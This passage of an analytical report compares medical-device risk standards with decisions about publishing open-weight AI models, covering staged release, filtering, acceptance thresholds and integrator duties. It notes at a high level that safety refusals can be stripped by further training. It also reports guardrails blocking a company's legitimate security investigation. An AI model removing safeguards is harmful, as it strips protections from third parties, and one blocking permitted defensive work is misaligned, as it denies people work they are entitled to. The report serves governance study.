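Choosing who gets access, and when, is also a control. It doesn't fit neatly into ISO's order because it leaves the model unchanged. The closest equivalent for a device is probably selling it at first only to a few trained hospitals.

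On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly ahead of two leading American closed models, but it was well behind both at turning flaws into working attacks.

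Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. By early September, Hugging Face showed about 410,000 downloads over the previous month, 37 compressed versions and 3 versions that other people had trained further. According to Axios, Z.ai had acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people used or changed the model after release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register for their models that are best at exploiting flaws, and have not set an end date for this requirement.

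The delay gave defenders time to find and repair some flaws before attackers had the model, and those repairs remain. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, but that total covers more than the two-week delay. The benefit shrinks with time because GLM-5.3 can turn a newly published security fix into an attack before users have installed it, as Epoch AI found with Firefox. Developers publish new fixes all the time, and a head start in August does not protect users from an attack based on a fix published in November.

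Tse and colleagues cite the release as a real example of structured access, but some of them work for Z.ai, so their endorsement is not independent. A two-week delay also seems short for organisations that take months to update their systems. Even so, it was probably better than publishing the weights on announcement day, and it put little burden on Z.ai.

In July 2026, Thinking Machines, an American AI company that releases open-weight models, proposed a more gradual path in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. At each step, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and widen access only when new evidence justifies it. The table shows the stages the paper describes and what would remain of each after the weights became public.

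| Stage | Purpose | What is left once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Early use by defenders | Find weaknesses and patch systems | The patches |
| Further training by vetted defenders, on the developer's servers | Build tools that detect and block attacks | The tools |
| Inspection of the model's inner workings by vetted researchers | Study how it fails | The findings |
| Monitored public use | See how people misuse the model and block them | Knowledge of the misuse, but no way to block anyone |

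In every row, the releaser keeps what it learned but can no longer monitor or refuse users. The stages therefore reduce risk after release only if somebody acts on the results, for instance by installing the patches. Thinking Machines stresses that the stages need not end in publication. This may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because a developer that has committed to a release date might publish even after learning something alarming.

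The proposal has no criteria for moving from one stage to the next. Thinking Machines admits this and says it will publish a more detailed framework. The company also has a commercial interest in the middle stages, since it sells a service that lets customers train models on its servers, but that doesn't make the idea wrong. A developer that hosts the training can monitor it and withdraw access, which it can't do with a downloaded copy. Misuse is still easier with hosted training than when customers can only send the model questions.

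According to Tse and colleagues, AISI also recommends opening access gradually so that developers and defenders can watch how people adopt the model. After release, hosting sites and companies that deploy the model would check who their users are and monitor what they do. A hosting site could refuse a suspicious user, but it could not stop an approved one from passing on a copy.

A developer could also publish most of a model and keep a small part on its own servers, so that nobody could run the model without connecting to them. Casper and colleagues consider this a possible step before full release. The developer could still do some monitoring, but constant communication with the servers slows the model, and attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts, at least in small models. An offline clinic could not use such a model.

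### When a control does harm

The redesigned duodenoscopes introduced new risks. By April 2020, the manufacturers had reported 10 malfunctions, such as removable caps or ends falling off during a procedure, although the FDA knew of no injuries.

Filtering can reduce the risk of misuse but increase the risk of accidents, which is a less visible effect. Rathi and Radford tested filtering on medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filtered models did about as well as guessing on questions from medical licensing exams. The models still answered common health questions, but their answers were about ten times less correct than an unfiltered model's. In the drug-dose example, a patient using such a model would be more likely to get a wrong dose.

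A releaser can reduce this new risk by teaching the model to refuse questions on the filtered subject. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, although some earlier research had suggested that a model needs to know about a subject to refuse properly. But refusals can wear off with further training, and a model with neither the knowledge nor the refusals may be worse for an ordinary user than an unfiltered one.

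A general-purpose developer is unlikely to remove all medical text from its training data but might remove virology, and the usual tests can miss what researchers would lose. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of general knowledge because those subjects overlap with the threat-related questions. Those questions also cover viral vectors, the modified viruses that gene therapists use to deliver genes. The study counted a lower score on the threat-related questions as a success, but a gene therapy laboratory would lose useful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't show, though they expect better filters to help.

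Other safeguards can also block legitimate work. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of a dangerous subject, stopped models from using an answer supplied in the prompt. Filtering doesn't prevent that use, while circuit breaking does, at least until someone trains the model further. But circuit breaking could also stop a doctor from getting a summary of a paper about an outbreak.

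Hugging Face had a similar experience in 2026 while investigating a security breach that involved OpenAI's models. Axios reports that guardrails on leading American models blocked the company's requests for help, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2. This is one incident, but it shows that a strict control can exclude defenders as well as attackers.

A developer could train a model so that its dangerous knowledge is concentrated in a small set of parameters, then remove those parameters before publishing the rest. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this would produce two models, a public one and a complete one for trusted users such as virologists. Researchers have so far demonstrated this method only at small scale. The virologists would also have to rely on the developer for access, and might lose the ability to run the model on their own computers, which is often why they wanted open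 weights.

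## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for deciding whether the risk that remains after controls is acceptable, but it lets them choose the acceptable levels. Two companies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about similar products while both following the standard.

### What a device maker has to decide

Senior managers first set a policy that takes account of the law in each market, international standards, the state of the art, and the known concerns of patients and clinicians. The maker then uses the policy to derive criteria for a particular device. For the ward machine with the cracked insulation, one criterion could be the limit on leakage current in the electrical safety standard. According to ISO, a machine that meets such a limit normally counts as acceptable on that point. Releasers of open-weight models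 have few comparable limits to use. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to these models.

The maker should fix its criteria before the assessment, because otherwise it may change them after a bad result. A consultant testified that DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, did something similar with its ASR hip implant, which it withdrew in August 2010 after about five years on the market. The implant shed metal debris, and patients needed replacement operations earlier than with older designs. According to RAPS (2013), which summarises Bloomberg's coverage of a trial, the consultant, George Samaras, said that in DePuy's internal tests the implant produced 16 times more chromium and cobalt debris than any of the company's other products. He said this should have counted as a failure, but the company "changed the protocol instead of fixing the flaw".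 The leader of the design team testified on video that DePuy had dropped a redesign for financial and business reasons.

Samaras was one witness in a contested case, but if his account is right, DePuy broke ISO's rules against adjusting criteria to fit a result and weighing the remaining risk against business advantages. ISO does let a maker reject a control that would make the device so expensive that patients could not get it.

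When a manufacturer has to weigh a remaining risk against the benefits, ISO leaves the judgement to people with clinical and technical experience, who should consider whether another product could provide the same benefit with less risk.

The maker then judges the risk of the device as a whole. It cannot add up the individual risks, because a burn and a missed diagnosis differ in severity, and the maker may know the probability of one from records but have to guess the other. ISO suggests plotting the risks on a chart to see whether many are close to the limit, comparing the device with similar ones, or asking experts who did not design it.

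*Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, gives the example of a single control that covers two separate risks. Safety training in an open-weight model covers many more. It makes the model refuse to write scams, encourage self-harm or explain how to make a weapon, and one person can remove all of these refusals together. A releaser that judged each risk separately, assuming that refusals mostly hold, would overlook that they fail at the same time.

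Finally, the maker tells users about the significant risks that remain, so they can weigh them against the benefits. ISO's guidance gives figures for lithotripsy, a procedure that breaks up kidney stones. Afterwards, about 10% of patients have blood in their urine or feel pain, and about 2% get an infection.

Annex I of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible without adversely affecting the balance of benefit and risk, so a maker cannot stop as soon as it meets its own criteria. ISO's guidance allows a company policy under which the maker does not further reduce risks that are below a certain limit. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019) advises makers that sell in Europe to apply control options cumulatively. A maker whose device already meets its criteria would therefore still have to add, say, a cheap automatic check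 that halved the remaining risk.

The EU rule would not require a developer to withhold a model entirely, because that would remove the benefit along with the risk. It is less clear whether the rule would require offering the model only on the developer's own servers, since many users would get most of the benefit and the developer could still block misuse. A releaser that followed the rule would have to explain which benefits need downloadable weights. Some clearly do, such as use in a clinic without an internet connection or on records that may not leave a hospital.

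### One criterion and three settings

Suppose the releaser of the drug-dose model sets its limit at 50 injuries per million answers. The earlier estimates were 10 for the hospital where a pharmacist checks each answer, 200 for the unchecked phone app, and 800 for the same app in an untested language, so only the hospital use is within the limit.

The releaser has only one set of weights to publish or withhold. Accepting the risk would be the wrong decision for everyone using the app, but rejecting it would deny the model to a hospital whose use of it would cause a fifth of the injuries the limit permits.

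Averaging the settings does not help much. If a share *h* of all answers comes from hospitals and the rest from the app in a tested language, the average is

10*h* + 200(1 − *h*) injuries per million,

which meets the limit when *h* is at least 150/190, or about 79%. The releaser doesn't know *h*. Even if it did, the app's users would still face four times the limit, and a good average would hide them.

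A device maker in this position could narrow the intended use. The releaser can do something similar by attaching a condition to its verdict, such as "acceptable where staff catch at least 75% of errors", the share the earlier calculation gave for this limit. A hospital can test whether its staff meet that condition. But the condition is only information for safety, so the releaser also has to consider the people who will ignore it. If 5% of answers came from unchecked apps and the rest from hospitals, the average would be 19.5 injuries per million, well within the limit, but the unchecked apps would account for just over half of the injuries.

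The app's benefits may also change the verdict. ISO expects the maker to try practicable controls first, and the app's developer could block any dose outside the normal range. If the risk were still too high, the developer would need to consider what patients would do without the app. Under ISO's guidance, makers should consider patients who have no other treatment or diagnosis available. In a village without a pharmacist, people might guess their doses and injure themselves 400 times per million decisions, so an app that led to 200 injuries per million would halve the harm. In a city where people could phone a pharmacist whose advice led to 10 injuries per million, the same app would lead to 20 times as many injuries as the alternative.

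The benefit depends on the setting as much as the risk does, and the releaser can see neither. It could publish the error rate and the condition, and leave the benefit-risk analysis to whoever builds the app. That seems the most honest course for ordinary accidents if someone builds the app as a product and carries out the analysis, but it doesn't help people harmed by someone who has no interest in the analysis.

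### When some people gain and others are harmed

Patients usually bear the risk of a medical device and also stand to benefit from the device. They can read about the risk of infection after lithotripsy and decide to live with the kidney stone. A pensioner deceived by a fraudster using an open-weight model did not choose the model, gained nothing from it and had no chance to read its warnings.

Device practice does deal with harm to people other than the patient. X-ray staff receive stray radiation for the patient's benefit, and ISO lists lead shields and information about radiation levels among the controls. ISO's guidance also covers cases in which a maker accepts more risk to the user to reduce the risk to the patient. The maker has to justify the trade and examine the combined risk with extra care. But hospital staff are trained and paid, wear dosimeters and can complain to an employer,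 so the precedent does not extend easily to strangers.

Combining benefits and harms into a single total can justify preventable harm to people who receive none of the benefit. Suppose a model helps clinics without specialists prevent 300 serious injuries a year, while abusers use it to cause 100 serious injuries to people who have never visited those clinics. The net result is 200 fewer injuries. If the clinics' benefit were ten times larger, the same reasoning would accept more than ten times as many victims, without anyone checking whether the abuse was preventable.

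A releaser could require that the total benefit exceed the total harm, and that harm to third parties stay below a separate limit, whatever the benefits. That limit could not be zero, since criminals use nearly every general-purpose tool, including phones and cars. It would stop a large benefit to one group from justifying unlimited harm to another. In its discussion of how people perceive risk, ISO recognises that they judge a risk differently when exposure seems involuntary or falls on a vulnerable group, which gives some support for a separate limit.

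ISO's definitions also fit this comparison badly. Harm covers injury and damage to property or the environment, but a benefit must be a positive effect on someone's health, on the management of patients or on public health. Tse and colleagues list four kinds of benefit from open weights: outside scrutiny, easier research, wider adoption and innovation, and a wider spread of power and gains. Examples include fine-tuning for languages that commercial developers neglect and more competition between firms. A device file could count a translated health service as a benefit, but not competition. That limit is too narrow for a general-purpose model, because much of the good it does will have nothing to do with health.

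With a wider definition of benefit, a releaser could list "innovation" and weigh it against any harm, which comes close to the business advantage that ISO excludes. One safeguard would be to require releasers to identify who receives each benefit and estimate how many people that is, as they would for each harm. The list of harms would also need to include lost savings, because ISO's examples of property are objects, data and equipment.

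### Marginal risk and the ancestry of a hip implant

Developers often avoid these totals by asking how much risk a release adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Tse and colleagues take the central argument from a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. If an open model only reproduces abilities that people can already get cheaply elsewhere, publishing it adds very little risk.

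The FDA has long used a comparative test for devices. Under the 510(k) process, a company may sell a device after showing that it is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", an earlier device on the market. The power morcellators and the DePuy hip implant both reached hospitals this way. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's predicates back through 95 different devices.

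Such chains can lead back to devices sold before Congress passed the device law in 1976. In an article quoted by The Rheumatologist, Dr Challoner notes that the FDA might never have assessed the original device, or perhaps any of its descendants, for safety and effectiveness. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* explains that equivalence means only that the FDA considers the new device at least as safe and effective as its predicate. Even a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled can serve as a predicate, unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court ruled against it.

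The steps were not trivial either. The ASR used two metal parts, whereas most earlier hips paired metal with plastic. UCSF (2013), reporting on the paper, says that metal-on-metal implants avoided clinical trials because their makers could claim equivalence to earlier devices.

The same thing can happen with models, even if every comparison is accurate. Suppose a developer may publish a model if it raises the total risk of some harm by no more than 5%. Twenty releases that each raised the risk by 5% would multiply it by about 2.65 (1.05²⁰). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases can compound into a large one even when each release looks acceptable. If the rule instead capped the total rise at 20% above a fixed starting point, the fourth such release would break it, because 1.05⁴ is about 1.22.

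Comparing a model with its rivals can reveal little about the absolute level of risk, as OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss shows. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, and DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models on that test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human experts. Each developer could truthfully have said that its release added little to what its rivals offered, yet together they had made near-expert performance on the test available for download.

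The case for comparative judgement is nevertheless good, and it is stronger for models than for hip implants. A patient who receives a worse implant instead of a better one suffers the full difference, whereas an attacker who can already download an equally capable model gains almost nothing from a second one. Refusing to publish the second would therefore protect almost nobody and would deprive honest users of it. Releasers can also often measure only how a model compares with others, because they have no reliable estimate of how many people will attempt an attack. ISO recommends comparing a device with similar ones when judging the overall risk.

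A marginal risk argument depends on choosing the right baseline. For a criminal, the baseline is the best model or tool already available, but for a patient with a dose question it may be a pharmacist. An equally inaccurate rival chatbot is a good reason to discount the risk to the patient only if the patient would otherwise have used it. Comparing a release with other models is therefore a better way to measure marginal risk from misuse than from accidents.

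It also needs evidence that developers seldom provide. Tse and colleagues say that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones.

American device law contains a partial answer to the problem of accumulation. According to RAPS, Congress always intended devices in the highest risk class to go through full premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device itself is safe and effective. In 1990 it told the FDA to schedule the change for the remaining high-risk devices, but by December 2012 the agency still had not finished, which shows how long a shortcut can last. The principle still seems right for models. Releasers would judge most abilities by comparison and set an absolute limit on those that could contribute to mass casualties. A releaser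 could also keep the baseline fixed for several years, or report how far its model is from both the latest rival and an older reference model.

### A framework written for open weights

In 2026, the companies Concordia AI and Z.AI published the most detailed attempt to set acceptance criteria for open weights. The paper, by Tse and colleagues, covers only models whose risky abilities approach or match the current frontier. They take their "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warnings) from a companion framework for AI models in general. They then ask how much margin of safety a model needs when its developer will have no control over it after release.

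The margin depends on four dimensions:

- *Deployment environment* is the setting in which people use the model, including any oversight and regulation. With open weights it can be a bank, a clinic or someone's bedroom.
- *Threat source* is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own.
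- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do to make a harm possible. For open weights, they assess what a well-resourced person could extract through further training, not the model's behaviour as published.
- *Societal resilience* is society's ability to withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The environment, the threat source and the capability together determine how much risk a release creates. The release crosses the threshold when that risk exceeds what society's resilience allows it to absorb. Tse and colleagues therefore think an open-weight model should reach a threshold at a lower capability level than a closed model.

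They do not say how much lower, but a simple calculation gives an idea. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a certain crime, and the model raises each person's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. That makes one extra crime a year. If the same model ran on the developer's servers and monitoring stopped 90% of the attempts, the figure would be 0.1. To match that, the open model could raise each person's chance by only 1 in 10,000, so its threshold would have to be ten times stricter. If monitoring stopped only half the attempts, the threshold would have to be twice as strict, so the right margin depends on how many attempts closed developers' monitoring stops.

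Tse and colleagues then sort models into three zones:

| Zone | When it applies to open weights | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable for the model and for altered versions, including ones without safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring through whatever feedback is available |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with controls by the developer and the hosting sites | Release in stages, restrict access, or offer the model on the developer's servers while deciding about the weights |
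| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

The green condition rightly requires the developer to accept the risk of the uncensored copy that someone will upload. A developer that rates its model green because the published version refuses dangerous requests misapplies the rule.

The yellow zone is less clear. Many of its controls stop working once the weights are public, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, so a yellow model should have to become green before anyone publishes it in full. Tse and colleagues do not report what evidence showed that the remaining risk was acceptable once the weights were public in Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3. If Z.AI reclassifies a model as red after publication, it cannot take the weights back, so the framework offers only a response by the wider ecosystem.

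Most of the uncertainty about the remaining risk comes from the safeguards, because that risk depends largely on whether safety training survives after release. Tse and colleagues want developers to report this uncertainty and account for it in later decisions, but they don't specify whether a model whose range of estimates crosses a threshold belongs in the zone above or below it. This is probably the most common case, and a developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose the lower zone.

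Resilience is also harder to assess for published weights, because they reach every society at once, and Tse and colleagues say the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on the society that receives it. Strict checks on DNA orders in one country don't help if an attacker can order from another, so for harms that cross borders the releaser should judge by the weakest relevant defence. Tse and colleagues also expect open release to strengthen resilience by giving defenders better tools, but they acknowledge that this lowers the net risk only if defences spread faster than the models improve and reach attackers.

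To account for accumulating risk, they recommend that developers periodically review whether the trend across releases has changed the appropriate threshold, which is better than judging each release alone. The review would be stronger if someone outside the company did it at fixed intervals, because each developer knows its own releases best and has little reason to count other developers' releases.

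### The EU's Code of Practice and Amazon's thresholds

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risk, which the law currently presumes of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to *How to Comply with the AI Act* (2025) from Georgetown University's CSET. The experts who led the drafting expected these obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Tse and colleagues note that the obligations extend to models under open licences. A small open-weight model that gives wrong doses would normally be outside the chapter, even if it injured many people.

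Under Commitment 4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider sets its own criteria for accepting systemic risk, as a manufacturer does for device risk under ISO 14971. It uses them to decide whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using the model. It must describe and justify the criteria, divide risks into tiers, and outline the safeguards it would need at each tier. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment from the beginning.

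Providers also have to estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier they have reached. Device makers have no equivalent duty. The estimate would be especially useful for open weights, because a developer that expects to cross a tier in six months could warn its users that the next model may stay closed.

The Code's timing rule is weaker than ISO's. A provider must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Neither deadline depends on when the assessment begins, so a provider could revise its criteria after seeing early results. But the Code requires a changelog explaining how and why each version differs, so a change like the one Samaras described would at least be recorded.

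The Code also has a form of predicate. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider may skip independent outside evaluation if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to another model that already complies. This is a better rule than the one that admitted the ASR, because the reference model must itself have passed an assessment. Similar scores would not be enough for an open-weight model, though, because a closed reference model may comply thanks to monitoring and filters that the open model will lose. A fair comparison would have to assess both models without those safeguards.

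Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets a critical threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it would let someone without expertise reliably produce and deploy such a weapon, with help that goes materially beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide. Before deployment, Amazon tests the model's maximum capabilities and then, separately, whether its safeguards are adequate. Senior leaders review the evidence and decide whether to launch. Amazon does not release a model over the threshold until its safeguards are adequate.

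If Amazon followed this rule literally, a model over the threshold would almost never qualify for open release. Several of the safeguards Amazon lists, such as filtering inputs and outputs and rapid repair after an incident, depend on control of the running model, which Amazon would not have over copies that others run. Amazon also trains its models to resist malicious fine-tuning, but no published method has yet resisted a determined attacker for long.

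The rule for models below the threshold is more permissive than it looks, because it measures help relative to what is publicly available. Amazon's example of an existing tool is internet search. If another company's open-weight model also counts, each competitor's release raises the baseline, and a model that would have crossed the threshold last year may fall below it this year without having changed. Amazon could prevent this by listing the tools in its baseline and the date it fixed the list. The threshold also covers only severe harms. A model could fall well below it and still help with fraud or fail the dose criterion of 50 injuries per million, and other parts of Amazon's safety program would have to catch these problems.

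### What irreversibility should add to the criteria

ISO's guidance discusses the cochlear implant, a device that restores some hearing and is very hard to take back because surgeons cannot easily replace its inner parts. These parts may have to work for decades, which makers cannot practically test before sale. Instead, they speed up wear in the laboratory to test for particular faults, estimate the reliability of the parts, and weigh the risk of failure against the likely improvement in hearing. The result depends on both the estimate and their confidence in it. ISO says that in some cases the risk outweighs the benefit.

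The criteria for published weights should likewise become stricter as confidence falls. In the dose example, the test of 500 questions gave an estimate of 200 injuries per million for the phone app but could not rule out 360. A company that hosts the model might reasonably act on 200 and correct the decision later if needed. A releaser should use 360, because it cannot correct the decision after release. The hospital would still pass on this stricter basis, with 18 injuries per million.

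A rate such as 50 injuries per million also ignores how long the harm continues. At a million answers a day, the app injures 200 people daily. If the provider notices the problem and fixes the model after 30 days, the total is 6,000. If nobody maintains the app and usage stays the same for three years, the total is 219,000. Even if half of its users moved to a newer product every six months, the unmaintained app would eventually injure about 53,000 people, nearly nine times as many as the fixed version. These larger totals apply only to apps that nobody monitors, because a developer that monitors its app can also switch to another model quickly. A releaser should expect some unmonitored apps and could limit total expected harm as well as the rate.

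The criteria also need to allow for changes in risk after release, because attackers will find better ways to retrain a model and connect it to better tools, even though its weights stay the same. The Code of Practice refers to the precautionary principle for risks that scientific data cannot yet fully assess, and says that providers should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when identifying risks. A releaser could allow for later attacks by testing the model with the strongest methods available and then requiring a further margin below the threshold. There is no established way to choose the size of that margin, but past improvements in attack methods would be a reasonable starting point. Some risks should fall over time, for example as software companies fix the flaws that a model can exploit.

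Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. When the evidence puts the risk close to the acceptable limit, waiting keeps both options available. But waiting burdens offline clinics and small research groups first, and it protects few people if equally capable weights are already public. Users may also value permanence, since a hospital that has built its records system on downloaded weights need not fear that the developer will withdraw them. A developer can weigh these considerations honestly only if keeping the model closed is a real possibility. Before testing begins, it should therefore write down which results would lead it to wait and which would lead it to offer the model only on its own servers.

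## Dividing the risk file between the releaser and those who build on the weights

When a model is published, the releaser's risk file is incomplete, because nobody can describe the patients, the staff or the user interface until someone builds a product. Medical device makers deal with the same gap when they build products, because many devices contain software that other people wrote for other purposes. The device maker has to account for that software in its own risk file.

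### Software made for no particular device

Under IEC 62304, software of unknown provenance (SOUP) covers generally available software, such as an operating system, and older software without adequate development records. Open weights fit the first description and often the second.

Suppose an integrator builds a tool for hospital pharmacists on the dose-answering model. Innolitics' *IEC 62304 Audit Report*, a consultancy's template for checking a company against the standard, lists the clauses on SOUP. For a tool that could injure someone, they amount to five tasks:

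1. Record exactly which model and version the tool contains.
2. State what the tool needs from the model, for example correct answers to at least 98% of questions about adult doses.
3. State the hardware and software that the model needs to run properly.
4. Check the supplier's published list of known faults for anything that could contribute to a hazardous situation.
5. When anything changes, including the version of the model, work out whether the change could create a new hazard or weaken an existing control.

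The list of known faults is the hardest of these to transfer. A supplier of ordinary software can describe a bug and the conditions that trigger it, and the device maker can then avoid those conditions. If a releaser published the 10 questions that its model got wrong in a test of 500, the integrator would know that the model gets about one question in fifty wrong, but could not tell which other questions it would miss. A list of conditions that make errors more likely, such as long prescriptions or doses in micrograms, would be more useful.

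The amount of work depends on the software's safety class. Under IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), an amendment to the standard, software is in class A if it cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk. If it can, it is in class B when the possible harm is a minor injury and class C when it is death or serious injury. The maker may count protections outside the software, including healthcare procedures, so a pharmacist's check could lower the class. Here the check would not reduce the risk enough, because the standard requires the maker to assume that the software fails. That assumption gives 500 injuries per million answers even in the hospital, ten times the limit of 50, so the tool would be in class C.

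The integrator may also want to change the model, for instance by training it on the hospital's prescribing rules. Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013), by experts from industry and from bodies that assess devices in Europe, covers the equivalent case for code. Open-source code is SOUP if a maker uses it unchanged, but a maker that changes the code must treat it as its own. For class C software, the maker must then document the detailed design of that code, which the standard doesn't require for SOUP.

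This is sensible for code, since whoever edits a program can read it. But nobody can write a detailed design for billions of parameters, especially not a company that has only adjusted them slightly. A workable reading would keep the original weights as SOUP and treat the extra training data, the training procedure and the tests of the resulting model as the integrator's own work. However, the answer is about source code and doesn't determine how to treat weights.

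In 2013 Team-NB also said that nothing really prevented a company from declaring all its software to be SOUP if it met the definition, although this could mean more work. In 2015 the IEC added a note that a device's whole software system cannot be SOUP. A company that adds a chat window to downloaded weights and sells the result as a device therefore can't classify the whole product as SOUP.

Many releasers could not satisfy Team-NB's example process for choosing suppliers. It treats the supplier of any class B or C component as critical, so the device maker must audit the supplier, on site or by questionnaire, and cannot use the software if the supplier fails the audit. An integrator that followed this process literally could not build the dose tool on weights whose releaser ignores questionnaires, or on a derivative from a pseudonymous uploader.

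St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development* that pre-trained models are a special kind of SOUP (software of unknown provenance) and need additional guidance. They asked 44 people at a medical device security conference in October 2025 to classify such a model, and 34% answered SOUP, 43% an AI component and 14% an integrated software item. These answers are weak evidence of confusion, because a model can be both an AI component and SOUP. It is more worrying that 9% did not know whether their device development used pre-trained models, though that is only about four people.

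St John Lynch and colleagues' checklist, which they compared with a 2024 Chinese standard on pre-trained models in medical AI, is a good guide to what a releaser might hand over. It covers the model's origin and architecture, the source and quality of its training data, its performance on its original task, whether it gives consistent answers to the same input, and how it copes with noisy or unfamiliar data. If the supplier provides too little, the device maker has to assess the risks itself, and they suggest that it test for the worst case.

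Integrators would still need to run their own tests even with good documentation. St John Lynch and colleagues describe a Swedish team that started with a language model already adapted to clinical text and still had to refine it extensively before it could adequately find adverse drug events in patient records.

The next edition of IEC 62304 will probably leave much of this unresolved. According to BSI's *Medical device software*, the draft covers health software with AI and keeps the requirements for SOUP, but leaves out data quality and the validation of an AI system's emergent characteristics. Critical Software, a software company, reports that the final draft stage began in May 2026 and that the IEC forecasts publication in early to mid-2027. The company expects regulators to take another two or three years to formally adopt the new edition.

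### What the FDA asks about borrowed software

The FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023) gives similar advice to companies that submit devices for American review. A device maker that uses off-the-shelf software generally gives up control over the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device. The FDA recommends that the maker answer six questions, and the table shows how an integrator might answer them for the dose tool.

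| Question | Possible answer for the dose tool |
|---|---|
| What is it? | The name, releaser, version and release date of the weights, and why they suit this device |
| What computer system does it need? | The processor, memory, operating system and the program that runs the model |
| What must users do, or be unable to do? | The settings a hospital may change, the training pharmacists need, and how the tool keeps out other software |
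| What does it do? | Drafts a dose for a pharmacist to approve, using data from the patient record system |
| How do you know it works? | Tests by the releaser and the integrator, their results, and a current list of defects |
| How will you keep track of it? | Where the integrator stores the weights, and how the tool detects a wrong version |

It is easier to check that a model hasn't changed when its weights are open than when it runs on somebody else's servers. Ideally, the FDA would like a device to check at startup that it has the right software and version, and to warn the operator and shut down safely if it doesn't. An integrator can check the weights with a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A company that calls a hosted model has to trust the provider not to change it.

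The FDA also recommends validating the device with every version of the software it may run on. Compression can change a model's answers, so a hospital that swapped in a compressed copy of the weights to save memory would be using a tool nobody had validated.

If a failure could probably lead to death or serious injury, the FDA recommends more evidence. Unlike the IEC's safety class, this judgement is made before considering any risk controls, so the pharmacist's check would not change it. In such cases, the integrator should show that the supplier's development methods were good enough for this use, for example by reviewing its design and test records. If the integrator can't do that and the remaining risk is unacceptable, the software may not be appropriate for the device.

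The releaser's records are important because no amount of testing the model will show an integrator which failures the releaser saw and decided to accept.

The integrator also needs a plan for when the supplier ends support, because the FDA warns that a software component available today may not exist in two years. Open weights are safer in this respect because the hospital keeps a working copy, but it may not hear about newly discovered faults and would have to fix or work around them itself.

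Annex G of ISO/TR 24971 gives guidance on building a risk management file for components and devices that were designed without using ISO 14971. An integrator could work in the same way with published weights, starting from the finished model and identifying its safety characteristics, the controls it already contains and the problems other users have met. But the integrator could not recover the releaser's reasons for accepting a risk unless the releaser had published them.

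### Telling the regulator in confidence

A supplier that doesn't want its customers to see certain records can submit them to the FDA in a device master file, which the eCFR defines as a reference source with details of a facility, process, methodology or component. The FDA set up this system so that it could evaluate a device properly without giving the device's maker direct access to a supplier's trade secrets. Several applications can refer to the same file, and the FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software suggests using one for software vendors' records.

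Vanderbilt (2024), a regulatory consultant, explains that a master file has no fixed contents, but it must be substantive and contain information that someone could reasonably regard as a trade secret or confidential. Once the FDA has cleared or approved a customer's device based on the file, the supplier cannot withdraw its authorisation for that submission. This suits open weights, because the device may keep using them whatever the releaser later wants.

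A releaser could use a master file for its training data sources, the list of terms it used to filter them, and the results of worst-case tests that would help attackers if published. If 50 companies built devices on the model, one file could support all 50 submissions. Each company would need the releaser's authorisation to refer to the file, so the releaser would learn who was building devices on its weights.

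However, a master file gives information to the regulator but not to the integrator, who still can't use it to identify hazards. A releaser that gives its weights away also has less commercial reason to prepare one than a vendor that sells components. Master files don't help with fraud or cyberattacks either, because those harms fall outside FDA submissions.

### How patients' insulin code became a device

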